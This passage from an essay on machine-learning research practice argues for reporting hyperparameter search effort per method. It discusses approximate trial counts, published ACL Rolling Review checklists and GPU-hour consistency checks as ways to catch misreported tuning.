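The trial count doesn't have to be exact. In the example with a standard deviation of 3 points, doubling the number of trials from 24 to 48 raises the expected best score by about 0.9 points. Writing "about 40" when the true figure was 55 therefore makes little difference, but leaving out 400 runs would be seriously misleading. ACL Rolling Review likewise accepts an estimate of total compute when the exact number isn't available.

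Busy authors may still fill in forms without thinking, because a "yes" takes no effort and reviewers rarely have time to check it. Publishing the answers should help somewhat. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), completed checklists appear with accepted papers starting with EMNLP 2025, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

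Errors are also easier to notice in numbers for each method than in a "yes", because readers can check the numbers against one another. In the worked report, the new loss had 69 runs of 30 GPU-hours each, which matches the stated total of 2,070 GPU-hours. If the authors had left out the exploratory runs but reported the true GPU-hours, the figures would not have matched.

A dishonest author could misreport how much tuning each method received, and even an honest author may hesitate to disclose it. Admitting to 40 exploratory runs, or to a baseline with no search, makes a paper look weaker than a rival that doesn't mention them. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, but that doesn't help much if only some authors report their searches. A required table with one column per method would make all authors disclose the same information, and reviewers would notice if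 the entry for a baseline such as DPO were missing.
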